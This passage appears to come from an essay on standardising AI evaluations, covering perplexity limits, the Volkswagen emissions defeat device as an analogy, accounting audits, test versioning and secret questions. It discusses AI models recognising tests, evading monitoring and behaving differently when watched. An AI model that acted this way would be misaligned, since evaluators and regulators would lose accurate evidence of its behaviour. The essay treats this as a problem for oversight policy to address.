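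Evidence from models that anyone can download suggests that a perplexity limit would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the leading open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of frontier developers, a year's progress would take about two years. Ivanov is unsure that the estimate would apply to them, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

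Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would check the figures. These measures cover much more of the danger but are harder to agree on. Companies can train models to do well on the tests behind an overall score, models may recognise when they are being tested for the ability to evade monitoring, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

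Kaplan is right that perplexity alone would be a poor limit, but Pachocki didn't propose using it alone. Larsen and colleagues sensibly argue that a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing development. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended.

The exchange also fits the distinction between sharing a record and obeying a limit. Anthropic published its curve 12 days after OpenAI did, although Pachocki had acknowledged that such figures help competitors. No law required either company to publish, and neither has yet accepted a particular limit. OpenAI's past figures are easier to trust because no limit depended on them when it trained the models. Future figures will deserve more suspicion if a low number can delay a release.

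### Car emissions tests

Emissions tests resemble AI evaluations more than plug standards do, because a failed test can keep a car off the market and software can make the car behave differently during the test.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official laboratory test. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion.

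The laboratory test had worked as designed, and every manufacturer had used the same one. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU added road tests to its laboratory tests in 2017. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how models behave in ordinary use, or to make tests so realistic that models can't distinguish them from it.

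The comparison with car emissions testing also fails. Chemists agree on how to measure nitrogen oxides, but there is no agreed way to measure deception by an AI model. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat the tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and no single line of code would reveal this. The emissions researchers could also get hold of ordinary cars, while outsiders usually can't get hold of a model that a company uses only internally. Some abilities, such as attacking a power grid, are too dangerous to test in ordinary use.

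### Financial accounts

Accounting rules are a better model for honest reporting. Companies write their own accounts and gain from making them look good, so investors don't rely on a common format alone. In the United States, a private board writes the accounting rules and the SEC enforces them. Outside auditors check listed companies' accounts, and executives who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison.

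Companies also adapt their behaviour to accounting rules. For years, many arranged leases on aircraft, shops and other property to keep what they owed off their balance sheets. The International Accounting Standards Board began work on the problem in 2006 and published a new rule in 2016, which took effect in 2019. The 13-year delay was harmful but tolerable because leases changed little in that time, whereas few AI tests would still be useful after that long.

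Accountants have two other advantages over AI evaluators. They can express nearly everything in money, and most transactions leave records with someone else. If Alder invents a $10 million sale, an auditor can check with the customer and the bank. But if Alder runs a safety test on its own computers and deletes the result, nobody else may have a record of it. A cloud provider might know how much computing power Alder used, but not what for.

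Financial accounts also mainly describe what has already happened, but regulators want an AI evaluation to help predict what a model will do in situations where nobody has tested it.

### Versions, records and secret questions

Standards bodies could deal with rapid change by giving each test a version number and an expiry date. The maintainers of MCP already do something similar by keeping retired features working for at least a year. But test scores from different versions are hard to compare. If Alder-3 scores 90% on version 1 and Alder-4 scores 60% on a harder version 2, the scores don't show which model is better.

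Evaluators can connect the versions by running some models on both. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses a related method from exam design, item response theory, to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. This method can estimate a model's score from only some of the benchmarks, so evaluators can replace tests that have become too easy without starting a new scale. They still have to agree on which tests to include, and every revision gives companies another chance to favour their own strengths.

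Standardising the record instead of the test avoids much of that argument. The model's version, its tools and the number of attempts matter for almost any test, and people who disagree about what deception is can still agree on how to record what they did. A common record for perplexity could include the source of the text and the number of tokens, so that readers could adjust for differences between companies. The format would need occasional updates, since a form from 2020 would probably have had no field for an AI agent's tools, but it should last much longer than any one test. Developers could still leave out bad results, so honest reporting would still need to be enforced.

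Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private. But developers can still train on similar material, and models can still recognise that they are being tested. Also, if a model runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy unless a contract or technical safeguard prevents it.

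Evaluators can limit leaks by using new questions each time, but this makes scores harder to compare. On a set of 100 questions, a model with a 50% success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If two equally good models take different sets of equal difficulty, their scores will differ by 7 points or more about a third of the time, since 5 × √2 ≈ 7. Reducing that difference from 7 points to 2 would take about 1,250 questions per set. Giving every model the same new set would take fewer questions, but evaluators would have to retest older models each time, and developers may have withdrawn some of them.
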